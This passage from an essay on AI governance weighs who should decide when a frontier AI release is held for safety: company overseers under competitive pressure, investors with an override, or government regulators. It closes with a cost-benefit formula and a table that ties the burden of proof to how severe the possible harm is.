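The argument for survival can leave an oversight body with almost nothing to do, because under the frontier test the least patient company limits how long its rivals can spend on checks. If two companies each need six months of checks, they could both wait, but if one releases its model today, the other soon has to follow, whatever its overseers think.

Anthropic argues that the industry has to slow down together. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government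 support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Karpf objects that the company asking for a slower race is the one winning it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's call, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Their support makes it less likely that the plan would benefit only Anthropic, though it did not commit them to anything.

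Amodei puts an outer limit on his argument, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Overseers also need a limit for less extreme cases. A careful company has to be able to study dangerous models and persuade others to listen, and it could probably do both while six months behind the leader. Setting six months as the maximum lag would leave overseers room to impose real holds and preserve much of the company's influence. Six months is a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly a company loses influence as it falls behind.

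### Leaving the last word to investors

The case for an investor override is that overseers who answer to nobody can make expensive mistakes, as Fried and Reiter think happened at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. An override lets investors act before such a mistake ruins the company.

This is a good argument that an override helps investors. Fried and Reiter don't claim that an override is also best for the public, since it weakens the overseers. They write that they don't know whether OpenAI's fully insulated overseers are socially desirable.

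The public case for an override also depends on the premise that weaker oversight at many companies is better than strong oversight at a few. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will ever choose overseers whom investors can't remove. OpenAI has such overseers largely because it began as a nonprofit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten companies each plan the same number of dangerous releases. Only one company will accept a fully insulated oversight body, which would stop 80% of the dangerous releases there. Five will accept a body that investors can remove, which would stop 40% at each company. The insulated body would then stop 8% of all dangerous releases across the ten companies, and the five removable bodies would stop 20%. The removable bodies would do worse overall only if each stopped less than 16% of the dangerous releases at its own company.

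But an average may not show which releases get through. Overseers who fear dismissal can still ask for two more weeks of tests, because investors will hardly notice. They will hesitate to order a six-month hold, which may be the intervention the public most needs. Five bodies that each stop many small harms but no large ones could be worse than one body that stops a disaster.

Supporters of an override can reply that many investors would also lose from a disaster. A large index fund owns shares in most listed companies, so a catastrophe would probably cost it far more than a delay at one of them. This argument doesn't apply to a founder or an employee whose wealth is mostly in one company, and at Anthropic the founders may be able to decide whether an override succeeds. An override would do less damage if any existing hold on a release continued for, say, 90 days after investors removed the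 overseers. Investors could still remove bad overseers but couldn't use the vote to force an immediate release.

### Handing the decision to public authorities

Most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no vote at the company that makes it. Even if the company shows restraint, its rivals can take whatever it gives up, as both Anthropic and Fried and Reiter point out. Only a government can bind all the companies in a country, so on this view it should decide how much safety the public is owed.

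In June 2026, OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*).

The following week, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for binding regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

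If every competitor had to pass the same tests, overseers could insist on thorough checks without risking their company's future, at least where foreign rivals were well behind or faced similar rules.

Amodei also wants companies to govern themselves better. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, so each needs checks on its power. He offers Anthropic's trust as one example and thinks the industry should explore mechanisms that go further. In the essay, he thanks three people who were then trustees and one of the directors the trust had appointed for comments on drafts. Consulting them makes sense, but people who help with the chief executive's policy essays may find it harder to oppose him.

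Law is slow. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Laws are also hard to correct. Amodei warns from experience with Anthropic's own policy that minor safety requirements can take 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can change its own policy much more easily, but that is also how Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause.

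Officials can act quickly without waiting for new legislation. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. But officials can misuse this power, as one judge found the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Amodei's proposal would limit the government's power to the four dangers and add protections against political favoritism.

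For now, the government has left much of the oversight to the companies. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

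In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would include embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Companies' oversight bodies are a poor substitute for a law that binds everyone, but they can act while legislators debate such ideas. They can also give legislators something to copy, as the safety frameworks did.

### Where the positions agree

Supporters of all four positions can accept that some dangers are bad enough to outweigh the company's survival. The Charter's promise puts humanity first, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if safe AI seemed impossible. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use an override when humanity is really at risk. A government with the power to block dangerous models could stop a release that would save the company from bankruptcy.

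None of the positions requires overseers to maximize profit, and on all of them restraint does more good when rivals share it. OpenAI promised in its Charter to join a safer rival, while Anthropic wants rivals to slow down together. The positions differ mainly on who decides that a danger is bad enough to justify restraint, and on what to do about harms well short of catastrophe.

### Should the line move with the severity of the harm?

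Amodei would tighten the rules as the danger grows. He compares today's models to aircraft, which can kill many people. He thinks later models may be more like nuclear material and threaten humanity as a whole. Altman similarly distinguishes catastrophic harm from local harm, and Anthropic's scaling policy covers only catastrophic risks.

A simple calculation supports treating them differently. A hold is worth its cost if:

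*p* × (1 − *q*) × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the release would cause a harm that the hold would prevent, and *H* is the size of that harm. *C* is the cost of the hold, and *q* is the chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. In the earlier example, each month of delay cost $0.8 billion. Suppose also that society would lose $50 billion if that company closed.

| Harm | Assumed size | Chance of harm needed to justify a one-month hold | Chance needed to justify closing the company | Chance needed to justify closing it if *q* is 90% |
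| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor: a wave of online fraud | $1 billion | 80% | Never justified | Never justified |
| Serious: a long regional blackout | $100 billion | 0.8% | 50% | Never justified |
| Catastrophe: an engineered pandemic | $100 trillion | 0.0008% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A minor harm rarely justifies even a month's delay. A serious harm can easily justify several months, but hardly ever the end of the company. A one-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe can justify closing the company. In the last column, competition raises the required chance tenfold, to one in 200, but doesn't remove the case for stopping. A law that restrained rivals would lower it again, so regulation makes a company's own sacrifice more worthwhile.

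The table's weakness is that nobody can reliably tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.005% one. Nervous overseers could justify almost any hold with the higher figure, and managers could justify almost any release with the lower one. A more practical approach is to change who has to prove what:

- For a minor harm, the overseers should have to show that the damage is likely and would cost more than the delay.
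- For a serious harm, they should need a specific test result or a credible account of how the harm would happen. They could then hold the model until the company's cash reached an agreed floor.
- For a catastrophe, they should need the same kind of evidence to start a hold, but the company should then have to show that the model is safe. Neither the cash floor nor an investor vote could end the hold.

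Anthropic already promises to meet a similar burden of proof when it is clearly in the lead. In his principles, Altman also favors caution under uncertainty and looser limits as evidence accumulates.

Overseers who wanted to avoid the cash floor could then call a danger catastrophic, and managers who wanted a quick release could call it merely serious. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could classify the danger without deciding on the release. They would need other clients or funding to afford to lose Anthropic's business.

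If the company failed during a hold with no cash floor, a buyer might release the model, as in the invented case of the trustees who bankrupted their company. The overseers would therefore need the power to keep the model out of any sale. They should also be required to tell the government what they found, because a rival might be only a few months away from building a model with the same danger.
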